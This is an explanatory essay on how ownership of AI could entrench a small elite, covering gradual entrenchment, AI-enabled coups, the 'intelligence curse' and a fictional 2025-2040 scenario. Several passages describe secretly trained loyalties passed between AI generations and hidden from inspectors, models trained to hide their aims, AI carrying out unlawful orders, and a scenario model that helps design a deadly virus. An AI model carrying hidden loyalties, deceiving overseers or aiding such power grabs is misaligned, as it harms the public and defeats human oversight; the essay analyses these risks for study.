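# How AI wealth could entrench an elite without a coup: the scenarios and the evidence

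## What does it mean for an AI-owning elite to become entrenched without a coup?

Researchers who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could leave a few people in charge of a country, or of the world, describe two ways this could happen. In the first, a small group uses AI to take over a government. For example, a president might order robot soldiers to close the legislature, or the head of an AI company might secretly control the drones it sold to the army. In the second, everyone obeys the law. AI takes over most paid work, its owners grow enormously rich, and governments come to draw their revenue from that wealth instead of from citizens' wages. Elections continue but decide less and less, and most people lose their say in government too gradually for anyone to identify when it happened.

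In a sudden seizure, a small group deliberately and quickly takes state power. In gradual entrenchment, wealth and dependence make a small group's power unaccountable and hard to reverse, without any illegal seizure.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, has written about both. In a March 2026 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, she sketched a slow version set in the United States. In her scenario, political parties pick their candidates with AI systems run by big technology companies, so the candidates suit the companies. Nobody has a job, and whoever offers the best handouts wins. A small group of oligarchs settles foreign policy and decides what gets investment. Hadshar worries that the vote would stop mattering, though she does not expect the United States to take it away.

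Both scenarios leave some humans in power. In a related account, gradual disempowerment, humans in general, including the owners of AI, lose influence as AI takes over the work that institutions depend on. Hadshar says she separates the two mainly for convenience, since much the same forces could produce either.

### Three tests of entrenchment

An elite can be rich without being entrenched, but evidence of wealth can easily be mistaken for evidence of entrenchment. Ten firms, most of them AI companies, make up a large part of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A commenter quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, took this as proof that centralisation is already here. The firms' share of the index shows that investors expect large profits from them, but not whether anybody can still overrule them. *How Could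 AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment; anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

Three tests make that demand more concrete. One is removal, or who can dismiss the people in charge. Wolfe writes in *The Eternal Power Elite* that in a normal democracy, a win does not vanquish the other side, which can go back to work and try again. The test has to apply to whoever really decides, because voters may be free to throw out a minister while a company executive, whom only shareholders can dismiss, makes the decisions that matter.

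Another is whether the powerful need other people's cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) observes that even dictators do. They need soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse, leak or walk out. Large projects need many such people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. AI workers could remove this check, unless the AI itself sometimes refuses. Anthropic asks its AI model, Claude, to do so in the document that sets out how Claude should behave. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a *California Law Review* article, the document tells Claude not to help concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's request, just as "a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". Such a rule applies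 most clearly to a coup, and less clearly to a company that grows rich through lawful sales and lobbying.

The last test is whether most people could undo the arrangement if they came to want it undone. In *Entrenchment*, Starr (2019) uses the word for changes that opponents find difficult to undo. His cases include aristocratic power and American slavery, which were both deeply entrenched and both fell, so an entrenched arrangement is not necessarily permanent. Hadshar gives some reasons why AI might make reversal harder than it has ever been. Strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting. AI systems could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator dies. And if one power came to dominate the world, no rival would be left to defeat it or to show that another system works better. She is still "kind of sceptical of 'forever' claims", and adds that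 a bad arrangement need not last forever to be worth preventing.

All three tests are matters of degree. It is also possible to fail one and pass the others, and the slow scenario depends on how one failure might lead to the next.

### Labour, capital and the loss of leverage

Labour is the work people do for pay. Capital is things built to produce other things, such as data centres, factories and software, and the money that buys them. AI capital is the part of capital that does work itself: chips, data centres, models and robots, and ownership claims on them.

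The labour share is the part of a country's income that goes to people for their work. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital and land. Worldwide, the labour share is about half of income, or roughly $50 trillion a year, according to Hadshar's overview for 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*. Automation can shrink this share. Suppose a firm has $100 million left after paying for its materials and spends $60 million of that on wages. If it replaces half its staff with AI systems that rent for $10 million, wages fall to $30 million. The other $70 million goes to the firm's owners and to the AI supplier, which may have very few staff of its own.

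Past automation did this to particular jobs, and workers moved to others. The slow story depends on labour-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots that do nearly all paid human work better or more cheaply than people. It does not exist yet, and forecasts of its arrival vary widely. In a 2023 survey that Hadshar cites, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to beat people at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of every occupation as late as 2116. Those answers are three years old, a long time in this field. Hadshar also allows that wages might rise first, if the tasks only humans can do become the bottleneck.

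If labour-replacing AI arrives, ordinary people lose both income and leverage. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), without redistribution, most income would come from owning capital and land, and people who own neither would find it ever harder to win back influence through hard work. People have leverage because they can withhold their labour, which nobody can confiscate, although a state can lock them up. Redistribution could replace the lost income without restoring the leverage. Hadshar expects governments to redistribute some of the wealth, but she worries that people who live on handouts, under a government that needs neither their work nor their taxes, have only its good intentions to rely on.

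Retired and unemployed people produce little, but they still vote and governments still court them, so failing the cooperation test does not automatically mean failing the removal test. Hadshar accepts that ideals matter, but she notes that only a minority of the world's people live in democracies, and she expects that AI could change what people believe quickly and in strange directions. Her points give reason to doubt this argument more than they refute it. The main dispute is whether people can keep a say when nobody needs them.

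### The sudden version

A coup fails the cooperation test by design. Davidson and colleagues consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at the skills that help a person seize power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can run robots in place of soldiers. They see three ways such AI would make coups easier.

Leaders could surround themselves with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to insist that military AI obey their orders. AI trained to follow one person would carry out unlawful commands that soldiers might refuse.

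The loyalty could also be secret. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve one person or group. The head of an AI company who had replaced its researchers with obedient AI could tell that AI to train the loyalty into the next generation of systems. Those systems would train it into their successors, and eventually the army would buy robots that had it. Inspectors with weaker AI than the company's might never find it.

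Or a few people could keep the strongest AI systems to themselves. Rising costs reduce the number of competitors, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research could get far ahead of the rest. Security rules could then limit access to a handful of insiders, who could hack the army's machines or secretly build their own. They would not have to outnumber the army, because coups succeed when other forces choose not to intervene. In 1967, for example, sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin.

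This argument concerns what would become possible, and the direct evidence for it is fragmentary. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to try. They also think the most likely culprit would begin by seeking a much more moderate amount of power, rather than setting out to seize a country.

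### Three routes, and why they mix

80,000 Hours' earlier page, *AI-enabled power grabs*, covered only deliberate takeovers by AI developers, soldiers or political leaders. Hadshar's overview includes power grabs as one of three routes to extreme power concentration.

Economic forces are the route closest to gradual entrenchment. Governments that get their revenue from AI companies may lose their self-interested reason to look after citizens, which is known as the intelligence curse. A company or country could also outgrow everyone else until it produced nearly everything, but only if, according to Hadshar, it started with more than half of world output, gave up gains from trade and stopped its technology from spreading. The leader in AI might also be the first to claim resources in space and then be able to hold them. Hadshar calls all of these scenarios quite speculative.

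The remaining route is epistemic interference, or damage to people's ability to see what is happening and to act together on it. Some of it could be unintentional, because change may come too fast to follow. Some could be deliberate, for example if a company trains the AI advisers that people rely on to slant their answers in its favour. Hadshar found little research on how this would work in practice. Her interviewer cited a study that found most people still get their news from mainstream sources and are harder to mislead than many suppose. Hadshar granted that things might turn out fine, but she expects AI systems to come between people and the news. She doubts that epistemic interference could produce extreme concentration by itself.

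She worries most about the routes combining. Wealth buys political influence, which makes a power grab easier. Whoever takes over a leading company or a government gains control of more money and information, and a confused public is slower to resist any of it. The link between wealth and politics is much older than AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on concentration in the AI supply chain, draws on Luigi Zingales's argument that a firm that dominates its market has good reason to seek political influence and the resources to get it, and that its market power and political power then reinforce each other. The paper also cites a formal model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites respond to a change in formal institutions by investing in informal power to weaken its effects. Policy can therefore change less than new voters hoped when a country extends the vote.

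The literature on coups also covers part of how power could become entrenched gradually. Davidson and colleagues argue that if governments could raise huge sums by taxing AI projects, citizens would lose some of their power to resist a coup. They also describe backsliding, in which an elected leader removes checks on the office step by step, sometimes until none remain. Sudden seizure and gradual entrenchment are therefore better understood as the ends of a range. Near one end, a handful of people have seized control, while near the other, a fairly broad set of companies and governments decides everything important and elections no longer affect the outcome.

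These scenarios require different speeds of AI progress. A company could probably raise a robot army in secret only if AI improved itself in a very fast loop, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Hadshar thinks outgrowing everyone else would also take quite a big explosion. But she thinks many of the economic changes could come late, after a gradual period, and governments could grow dependent on AI revenue without any explosion. A president who demands obedient military AI from several competing suppliers would not need an explosion either, so slow progress would not rule out every coup.

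Specialists disagree about which part of the range deserves most attention. Hadshar gives economic and epistemic forces more weight than Tom Davidson, her co-author on coups, does. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing her overview, she calls the overview an interim view of a field without a consensus. Some of her colleagues mainly worry about people who want power, and others about incentives that would give power to people who never sought it. She is also unsure whether it is better to stop a power grab late, when it is recognizable as one, or early, when it looks like a slow erosion of checks and balances.

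### What a scenario can show

Much of the writing on this subject consists of scenarios, which are detailed stories about an imagined future, often with dates. Hadshar's overview includes one about a fictional company called Apex AI, and she calls the story made up and very stylised.

A scenario shows how one event could lead to another. It has to name who acts, what they want and why nobody stops them, so a reader can point to the step that looks wrong. A claim like "AI will concentrate power" is hard to dispute because it is so vague.

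Each event added to a scenario can only make the whole story less probable, even though the extra detail tends to make it feel more likely. If a scenario needs five things to happen, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the full sequence has a chance of about 17%. But many different sequences could lead to the same outcome, so the low probability of one sequence is not a reason to dismiss the outcome. It is more sensible to assess each step separately. For example, it is an economic claim that AI companies will come to pay most of a country's taxes, and a political claim that a government funded this way will neglect its citizens. Oil states provide decades of evidence on a similar political claim.

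## Why might states and companies stop needing ordinary people?

The term "intelligence curse" comes from *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025). They argue that labour-replacing AI would remove powerful organisations' main reason for treating people well, which is that they need them. They present this as what will happen if nobody acts to prevent it.

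In this scenario, companies replace their staff with AI, starting with the most junior. People with money, who now have trouble hiring the best people, can then buy talent as easily as machinery. People who start with nothing lose most of their routes to power. Once governments and companies no longer need people's work, they benefit less from looking after people and face less risk if they neglect them.

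The argument does not require an intelligence explosion. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that AI will improve gradually, with a shortage of capable robots holding back growth and several companies and countries still competing. But readers who think some large class of valuable work will always need people can reject the argument's first step.

### Pyramid replacement

Drago and Laine ask the reader to imagine a large company in the 2000s that buys laptops for all its staff. The laptops make nearly everyone more productive, but they can't do an analyst's job, so the company still needs its analysts. In their scenario, by 2030 the company can use an AI system that does any task 20% faster and 10% better than its junior employees, for $10,000 a year per job. They call this a saving of at least 80%, which implies that a junior employee costs $50,000 or more. The figures are invented, but ordinary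 competition would push companies to make the switch, because a company that kept its junior employees out of kindness would lose business to competitors that replaced theirs.

They concentrate on large white-collar firms, where a few senior people sit above many junior ones. Such a firm hires graduates every year, gives them its simplest work and trains them, because it will need some of them to replace managers who leave. AI then takes over this pyramid from the bottom, in six stages:

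1. The firm hires fewer entry-level staff. Nobody loses a job.
2. Entry-level hiring stops, and hiring at the next level up shrinks fast.
3. The remaining entry-level staff go, often when a recession or a bad quarter gives the firm an excuse for layoffs. Managers start to feel the effects.
4. AI does almost every job in the company. Shareholders demand it, since competitors are doing the same.
5. Only the top executives remain, directing a large number of AI agents.
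6. At a few firms the board replaces the executives too, and no human manages the company from day to day.

In a 2025 interview on the Limitless Podcast, the two said they expected companies to replace entry-level workers first because AI was getting good at short tasks sooner than at long ones, and because executives are unlikely to make themselves redundant. Companies can also cut entry-level jobs without firing anyone. The two said their model was most likely to be wrong about middle managers, who might lose their jobs first if AI makes managing much easier while firms still need many people to do basic work.

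They call the sixth stage their most speculative, and think long-range planning, taste and local knowledge might keep human chief executives ahead of AI for years. Regulation, unions, sceptical bosses and weak competition could slow the earlier stages. Manual work might instead change little until capable robots arrive, and then change a great deal at once. Some professions have legal protection, but that may protect the job title more than the work, since a human judge could keep the post while asking an AI model for every ruling.

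Economists often reply that automation has raised wages in the long run, despite setbacks. In *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Drago answered that earlier machines took over physical labour but could not think, so people kept that advantage. AI companies openly aim to build systems that do everything a person can do, better and more cheaply.

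Having a job also doesn't guarantee a decent wage. Drago and Laine cite the researcher Matthew Barnett, who describes several ways AI could push wages down. A huge supply of AI workers would make equipment scarce by comparison, so each extra worker, human or AI, would add less output. Landowners could take a growing share of output because nobody can make more land. Competition could also drive pay below what keeps a person alive, because AI systems don't need to eat. Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125, though wages could fall a long way without falling that far.

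### What money has trouble buying

A rich company can buy a factory or a data centre more easily than it can buy excellent work. Drago and Laine give the example of start-ups, for which investors and larger companies pay enormous sums because they believe a few people will beat much richer rivals.

They see several obstacles to buying talent. People without talent in a field struggle to recognise it in others, so buyers miss much of it or rely on credentials. Talent is also scarce, especially talent with credentials. The most talented people are often the least willing to sell their skills. A mathematician who loves elegant proofs may not want to spend a career checking dull code, and a gifted entrepreneur would probably make a poor employee.

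AI would remove these obstacles because its owners can copy it. Once one AI system proves to be a brilliant researcher, anyone who can pay for the chips can run the same system, so buyers don't have to sort through unproven candidates. The copies compete with each other, so the price drops. They will also do the dull work, within the limits of their training, which may include refusing certain requests, as Anthropic intends Claude to do. In an earlier essay from January 2025, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago compared this to filling up a car, since a driver doesn't interview ten petrol stations and gamble on the one most likely to get the car home.

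The next step in the argument, that cheap talent gives the rich a permanent advantage, is less certain. If copying makes brilliant researchers cheap, a founder with little money can use them too. The rich stay ahead only if results depend on how much AI a person can run, so that a fund with a million copies beats a founder with ten. Drago and Laine assume this, since they expect capital to buy superhuman work easily in any field. That seems plausible for work like drug discovery, where more copies can test more ideas, but less plausible where the hard part is winning customers' trust or getting a regulator's permission.

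### Fewer ways to rise

Drago and Laine care about outsiders because people who already have power seldom push for big changes to an order that suits them. Much change comes instead from people who start with little, become hugely successful and then use their success to bring it about. The essays describe the main ways of doing this.

Starting a business has recently become easier because AI tools let a small team do more without hiring. That could last for some time if AI still needs a person to direct it. But an investment fund might eventually fund hundreds of start-ups run entirely by AI, without having to find human founders. In the hard sciences, according to one forecast from April 2025, human achievement may end within a few years, because AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check.

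Ideas are a less obvious case. John Maynard Keynes and Friedrich Hayek did technical work in economics, but their influence came from the worldviews they promoted, and promoting a worldview takes moral judgement as well as correctness. Drago and Laine suspect that such thinkers matter so much partly because genius is rare. If AI produces thousands of ideologies, perhaps none will stand out, and those written by humans may be the least likely to.

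They expect politics to change least. Most voters probably want human politicians, and politicians write the rules about what AI may do. AI could help newcomers by making campaigning cheaper, or it could help whoever has the most money if the most expensive AI is much better. War hasn't been a good route to power for outsiders since Napoleon, because a modern army needs an enormous industrial base. Cheap drones might change that, and AI might make coups easier, but the authors doubt that either would bring disruption anyone should want.

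Drago and Laine think it unlikely that governments would redistribute wealth to make up for a loss of social mobility. They rely on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that attributes the large reductions of the past to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never to a deliberate political choice. They note that the book has held up fairly well against its critics, at least by its author's account. They add that countries racing to use AI will be trying to attract the owners of capital. In a footnote, they allow that a new political movement might break the pattern, for instance because people without jobs could spend all their time on politics. That possibility deserves more attention than they give it, because in a democracy where most voters had lost their wages, redistribution would be an obvious thing to vote for.

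A vote would help only people in the right countries. States would find it hard to extend a basic income to foreigners, and they'd have less reason to admit immigrants once immigrants' work had no economic value. The paper warns of something like a global caste system based on country of birth.

### Why powerful organisations look after people

*The Intelligence Curse* argues that this matters politically because powerful organisations care about people out of self-interest rather than goodness. People offer them a return, usually through taxes or profits, and can threaten their hold on power through votes or revolt.

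The return a state gets from its people explains much of what it ordinarily does for them. A state that taxes its citizens' work collects more when they are more productive, so it has reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts. Companies also have reason to treat people well when they need their work. Technology firms in Silicon Valley have offered free meals from celebrated chefs and done their employees' laundry because they badly needed people who could easily leave for a competitor.

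An invented example shows how AI could change the calculation. Suppose a state spends 150,000 to put a child through school, which adds 600,000 to the child's lifetime earnings. The state taxes earnings at 30%. AI then cuts the added earnings by 90%.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Added lifetime earnings | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| Tax the state collects on them | 180,000 | 18,000 |
| Cost of schooling | 150,000 | 150,000 |
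| Result for the state | gain of 30,000 | loss of 132,000 |

The state breaks even when schooling adds 500,000, so AI only has to reduce the benefit of schooling by a sixth to remove the state's financial motive for providing it.

No government decides whether to fund schools on this calculation alone. Parents vote, many people think children have a right to education whether or not it pays, and most people are fond of children. The calculation also leaves out the value of having somewhere safe for children to spend the day, and it counts tax received in forty years as equal to money spent now. A state could still afford the school despite a loss of 132,000, and if AI makes the country far richer, the expense could be trivial. But the state would lose its financial reason to fund the school, which would have persuaded even a government with no interest in children.

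Drago and Laine use this distinction to argue against the idea that jobs like teaching are safe. They agree that most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, but parents without wages can't pay for one, and a state that gets nothing back from education has less reason to.

That leaves the threat ordinary people pose to those in power, which in an autocracy is revolt. The paper predicts that AI surveillance would catch most plots early and armed drones would defeat the rest. Even a ruler who had bought off the public with generous welfare could withdraw it once the danger passed. In a democracy the threat is mainly the vote, which AI doesn't abolish, and the paper concludes that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. This concession is important because it means the argument is much stronger for autocracies than for countries where people can still remove the government.

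When his interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution pointed out that governments still look after pensioners, Drago replied that pensioners have spent some forty years working and paying into the system. He added that the United States treats retired people far better than it did before the New Deal of the 1930s, which workers helped to win through mass unrest. His reply explains how pensions began better than why they last, because retired people can't withdraw work they have already done. But today's workers have leverage, and they expect to retire themselves. Pensions might be much less secure in a country where everyone was a pensioner and nobody could strike to protect them.

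### The comparison with oil

Drago and Laine took the name from the resource curse, the disputed finding that resource-rich countries tend to have worse government and slower growth. They have in mind rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing their people's work. Extracting oil takes a lot of capital, a few organisations control it, and a government that sells it doesn't depend on its citizens for money. They think the same would be true of AI.

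They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies brought in 11.5% of it in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil brings in about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. The authors would conclude that the curse was taking hold if taxes on AI companies and their business customers made up as large a share of revenue as oil does in those countries. They acknowledge that Norway shows a country can live partly on oil and still look after its people. On the Limitless Podcast, Drago called oil an example or analogy and said the argument doesn't rest on it alone.

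They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still depends on engineers, officials and soldiers, and AI and robots could do all of their jobs. Oil also runs out, so oil states have a reason to develop other industries, and therefore their citizens' skills, before then. Saudi Arabia is attempting this now. A government living off AI wouldn't have to plan for its source of income running out.

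In one respect, though, AI looks less dangerous than oil. Whoever holds the land can keep others away from an oil field, but a copy of an AI model can run anywhere with enough chips. If many companies sold AI of about the same quality, competition would push down prices and profits. Drago told his interviewer that making AI a cheap commodity is necessary but not sufficient for breaking the curse. Cheap AI would also undercut human workers more severely, and the profits might move to the owners of chips, land and energy.

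The paper *Position* (2026) argues for a token tax, a form of robot tax. It agrees that states funded by AI capital would lose their incentive to look after citizens, and urges governments to pass the tax before that happens. This remedy is awkward because a state that taxes AI to support its citizens also comes to depend on AI for its revenue. The paper also overstates the oil comparison. It describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, whereas Drago and Laine cite Oman for the rapid growth of its public services and a steep fall in child deaths.

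### Who would buy anything?

Drago argues that companies can do without ordinary people as customers by selling to each other and to governments. If he is right, the need for customers would not give companies a lasting reason to keep people solvent once they lose their wages. He imagines an economy with fewer cafés and phone cases and many more data centres, where what matters is land, energy, computing power and intelligence.

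An economy could keep growing by producing what states and a few rich owners want, even if most people bought very little. States want territory. Rich owners might want to colonise Mars, excavate the oceans or live in great luxury, and all of them will want to protect their position, which could absorb almost any amount of money. A café chain would suffer badly if its customers had no income, but it couldn't fix the problem by paying its own staff more, because they would spend most of the money elsewhere. Companies would have to act together, or a government would have to make them.

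### From a static Norway to extinction

The best default outcome that Drago and Laine describe is a society like a richer, more unequal Norway that hardly changes over time. AI wealth reaches everybody, as oil wealth does in Norway, and everyone lives well. But people without much capital have no chance of affecting the wider world, and their ambitions shrink to the social life around them. Powerful people owe their position to some advantage from before AI took over, such as an uncle who worked at OpenAI.

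In a worse case, AI trillionaires hold nearly unlimited power, and a permanent aristocracy forms based on how much people owned when labour-replacing AI arrived. The authors expect the people underneath to accept this, as most of the feudal underclass did, with superhumanly persuasive AI helping to win them over. In the worst case, humanity dies out, possibly through a long, slow process that keeps favouring AI's power over human prosperity.

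Extinction would require a further step beyond the entrenchment of an elite, in which the owners of AI also lose control or stop caring whether anyone else survives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. It also argues that decision-makers who refuse to replace people with AI would eventually lose their place to others who agree to do it.

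Drago has also described how the slow version could turn into a sudden one. In his sketch, a computer science graduate can't find a job in 2030, while companies report record profits with half the staff. About half of American federal revenue comes from income tax, so as jobs disappear, the money for unemployment benefits runs out while more people need them. By 2040 a basic income has passed but doesn't pay enough, people are angry, and a few very powerful companies have begun to see the government as a nuisance. He thinks this would be an ideal moment for someone to take over, whether democratically or not.

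Other writers are more cautious about how likely these outcomes are. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores an outcome in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but he calls it a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but very serious. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which surveys the debate, treats the intelligence curse as a hypothesis. Drago and Laine make a much stronger claim when they use the word "default", but their essays do more to show that the outcome is possible than that it is the most likely one.

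### How the argument developed

Laine first made the case alone, in an essay called *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, published on 28 December 2024. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any work a person can.) He argued that AI would make capital matter more and people less, which would weaken society's reasons to care about people and entrench whoever was already powerful. He worried most that society would stop changing. He worried less about poverty, because he thought governments with very capable AI could afford a basic income.

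Drago named the idea a few weeks later, added the comparison with oil and expected a much worse outcome. He wrote that, by default, a few people would be extraordinarily wealthy and the rest would live in mass poverty, and that this would be fixed within one to five years of AI overtaking people at most economic activity. The joint series, published that April, contains both men's fears, so it presents both comfortable stagnation and wages too low to live on as possible default outcomes.

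Many readers thought Laine's essay was about money. Scott Alexander's reply on Astral Codex Ten, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, summarised it as a prediction of eternal, stagnant wealth inequality. On this reading, everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return, so nobody would overtake anyone richer. Other readers discussed whether to save as much as possible before AI arrives.

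About a year later, Laine reviewed his own essay and said that many of these points were good but tangential. His subject was power, and what happens to most people when institutions can stay strong without them. He especially hadn't wanted anyone to respond by taking a job at an AI company or a trading firm to accumulate capital. A generous basic income would answer the worry about money but not his concern about power.

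Another question in the review, which Laine couldn't answer, is how far selection explains why modern institutions treat people decently. Incentives influence rulers who can see, for example, that educated citizens pay more tax. Selection works even if rulers don't see this, because states whose arrangements suit the technology of their time tend to win wars and markets, and the others copy them or disappear.

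*The Intelligence Curse* supports selection mainly with historical evidence. The historian Ian Morris argues that almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, and that industry later favored states that had educated workers, prosperous consumers and enough freedom for science and business. In *Anarchy as Architect*, MacInnes and colleagues trace a similar pattern in ancient weapons. Bronze made very effective weapons but was scarce, so a small class of warriors in chariots could dominate everyone else. Power and wealth became more evenly spread once armies used iron, which was plentiful enough to arm all their soldiers.

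These cases make selection believable, but they don't show how much of modern decency it accounts for. Liberal ideas, rising wealth and industry spread over much the same centuries, so their effects are hard to separate. Drago and Laine credit all three with making states care more about people. They expect AI to increase wealth, affect ideas in some complicated way and remove the incentives to care. If ideas were the main cause, people might keep their protections long after they stopped being useful. Drago says incentives are not "ironclad" and gives examples of people acting against them, including George Washington's decision to give up power and the British vote to leave the European Union, which he thinks probably went against the country's economic interests.

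Whether a state would keep supporting people it no longer needs also depends a lot on how hard states compete. If keeping everyone comfortable cost a very rich country 2% of its output (an invented figure), a rival that abandoned its people could spend that much more on chips and weapons. That could decide a close race but would hardly matter in a lopsided one. Drago and Laine reply that neither competition nor greed has a natural limit, and that tensions between countries have risen even though the world is richer than ever. If a single power won outright, the pressure would go away, but everyone would depend on the character of whoever ran it, and of each successor. Countries might also use AI to reach agreements that limit competition. Drago and Laine would welcome that, but they expect AI to replace workers first.

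## What happens in the scenario history that runs from 2025 to 2040?

Rudolf Laine has also told the argument as a story. He published *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) in three parts on his blog, No Set Gauge, and then as a single piece that February, two months before his joint essays with Drago. It is written like a history of those years, with product names, election results and production figures. Laine made it very specific because he wanted concrete guesses instead of general talk about trends.

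A lot of the story is about software, physics, art and AI-powered cults. Power also shifts, mostly through events that look like ordinary business or politics at the time.

### Office jobs without much work

Young programmers lose out first. By 2026 AI writes code so well that companies almost stop hiring software engineers, but they don't fire many. Managers who don't understand the software are afraid of breaking it, and the rest don't want a smaller department. The young people who can't get hired are few and seldom vote, so politicians have little reason to notice them.

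Wealth then starts to matter more than talent in business. From 2027 a rich person can have AI look for business ideas and start a hundred companies at once. If they spend $100,000 on this over a year, most of the companies fail, but a few succeed with products for tiny markets, such as a system that lets a dozen Brazilian schools take bids for their lunches. Together, the companies return somewhat more than the stock market. Two clever graduates with a good idea now have little chance of success, because a hundred better-funded competitors can copy their product as soon as they launch it.

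By the end of the 2020s most office workers in rich countries oversee AI systems. Team meetings, checking the AI's progress and approving the decisions that a law or contract reserves for a person take a few hours, and they spend the rest of the day chatting or looking at their phones. Companies could fire most of them, and some try. This sometimes goes well, but sometimes a company finds out too late that somebody it fired knew something essential that nobody had written down. Mass firings also attract online mobs and politicians. Most companies are making good money anyway, so they keep their staff but stop hiring, even to replace people who retire. They do drop their foreign contractors, which causes them no political backlash but badly hurts India and the Philippines.

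In the scenario, most companies stop hiring and stay at that stage for years. People who already have office jobs keep their salaries, but their children can't get office jobs. This is gentler than the pyramid replacement that Drago and Laine describe, in which shareholders soon demand that AI do almost every job.

Governments then start writing the arrangement into law. In 2028 many Democrats want to require that a human be "in the loop", or take part, in certain corporate and government decisions. Critics object that these people will just approve whatever the AI decides. Some supporters agree, but say the jobs are meant to be a disguised basic income for a country that can't yet afford a real one. The Republicans call the proposal a jobs scheme for Democratic voters and win the presidency that year, helped by a strong economy. The European Union passes a milder version, and by the early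 2030s the United States has a patchwork of compulsory human roles too.

The blogger Scott Alexander found this the most interesting part of the story, according to *L Rudolf L*, an archive page about Laine that reproduces his reaction. He compared it to the "hereditary fiefdoms" of American dockworkers, which had recently been in the news. The comparison is imperfect because dockworkers can close a port, while a worker whose only task is to approve an AI's decisions can hold up a company only for as long as the law requires that approval. The company no longer needs the worker's labor, so the worker depends on the legislature to keep the requirement in place.

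### The PROSPER Act

Robots take longer than software because they have to learn from practice in the real world and factories have to build them. OpenAI's first household robot costs about as much as a cheap car, and only about 15,000 reach customers in 2029. By 2033, manufacturers ship 40 million humanoid robots a year. In 2034, robots can in principle do most building, farming, plumbing and electrical work.

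In the months before the 2032 election, about a hundred thousand Americans lose their jobs directly to robots. The Democrats offer manual workers retraining and more human jobs in government, education and law. Many voters don't want retraining for a ceremonial role in an office whose culture they dislike. The Republicans narrowly keep the White House by promising an alternative, which they pass in 2033 and which Laine calls the PROSPER Act (Promoting Robot Ownership and Small-business Prosperity through Economic Restructuring).

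The law bans robotics companies from selling everyday robot services directly to the public, with exceptions for industries such as defence and mining. Ordinary people can take out loans to buy robots and hire them out, but they need a licence from the local authorities. Each licence covers one territory, usually of 30,000 to 150,000 people, and no business may work in more than one. Laine's example is Joe Smith of Prescott, Arizona, who gets a government loan and buys ten plumbing robots. The robots fix the pipes, and AI does the planning and the accounts. Joe does very little, but officially he owns a small business and isn't on welfare.

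Joe's robots are much the same as everyone else's. If ten people in Prescott hire out identical robots, they undercut each other until nobody makes a profit, so a licence is worth having only if the authorities refuse it to others. Licence holders therefore put their effort into influencing whoever grants the licences. Those who began with the most money and the best connections often win, and competition law usually does no more than keep a second firm in business. In some places, the leader of an AI-powered cult announces who deserves a licence.

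Even an honest system would give few people a licence. If the country had 5,000 territories, each with 20 kinds of robot service and three firms providing each kind, there would be 300,000 licences for about 340 million people, or roughly one for every 1,100. These figures are invented, but they fit Laine's rules. In the scenario, social life comes to revolve around the few families who own something that brings in money, whether a robot licence, a protected job, property or shares. Marrying into one of these families becomes a common ambition. Many other people stop trying to earn an income and move to wherever housing is cheapest.

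The law probably spreads ownership more widely than the robotics companies would have on their own, but it also gives a small local class a strong reason to keep everyone else out. No real law like it seems close. The Robot Report describes two robotics bills introduced in the real Congress, one to set up a national commission and the other called the Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025. Both address American competitiveness rather than the question Laine's voters are arguing about, which is who gets to own the robots.

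### An elite that feels less and less obliged

A national elite of powerful politicians, billionaires and senior advisers sits above the local families. Their view of the public begins to change long before most of the robots arrive. By 2027 some forward-looking politicians privately realise that a shrinking population won't harm the national interest once AI runs the economy. By 2030 anyone determined enough can find an AI model that will design a deadly virus. Security officials in the United States and China worry about this less than they otherwise would, because a state with robot workers and soldiers could survive the death of most of its people. American war plans have AI ready to replace any defence staff or heads of critical industries who die. By 2034 the American military can field millions of robot soldiers and hundreds of millions of small drones.

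For much of the 2030s, members of the elite still feel some duty towards everyone else. The feeling fades late in the decade, as they sense that their position doesn't depend on the public. They mainly compete with each other for status, and they also badly want to beat China. Anyone who drops out loses their place to somebody who hasn't. Funding for ordinary people becomes like the foreign aid budget. It has moral support, but politicians keep trying to cut it because no powerful group gains from it.

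Nobody in the United States seizes power in this scenario. Companies decide not to hire, voters choose presidents, Congress passes a law and local officials issue licences. Public opinion still matters as late as 2036, when outrage at atrocities in Venezuela helps push the president to overthrow its government, which by then takes the press of a button.

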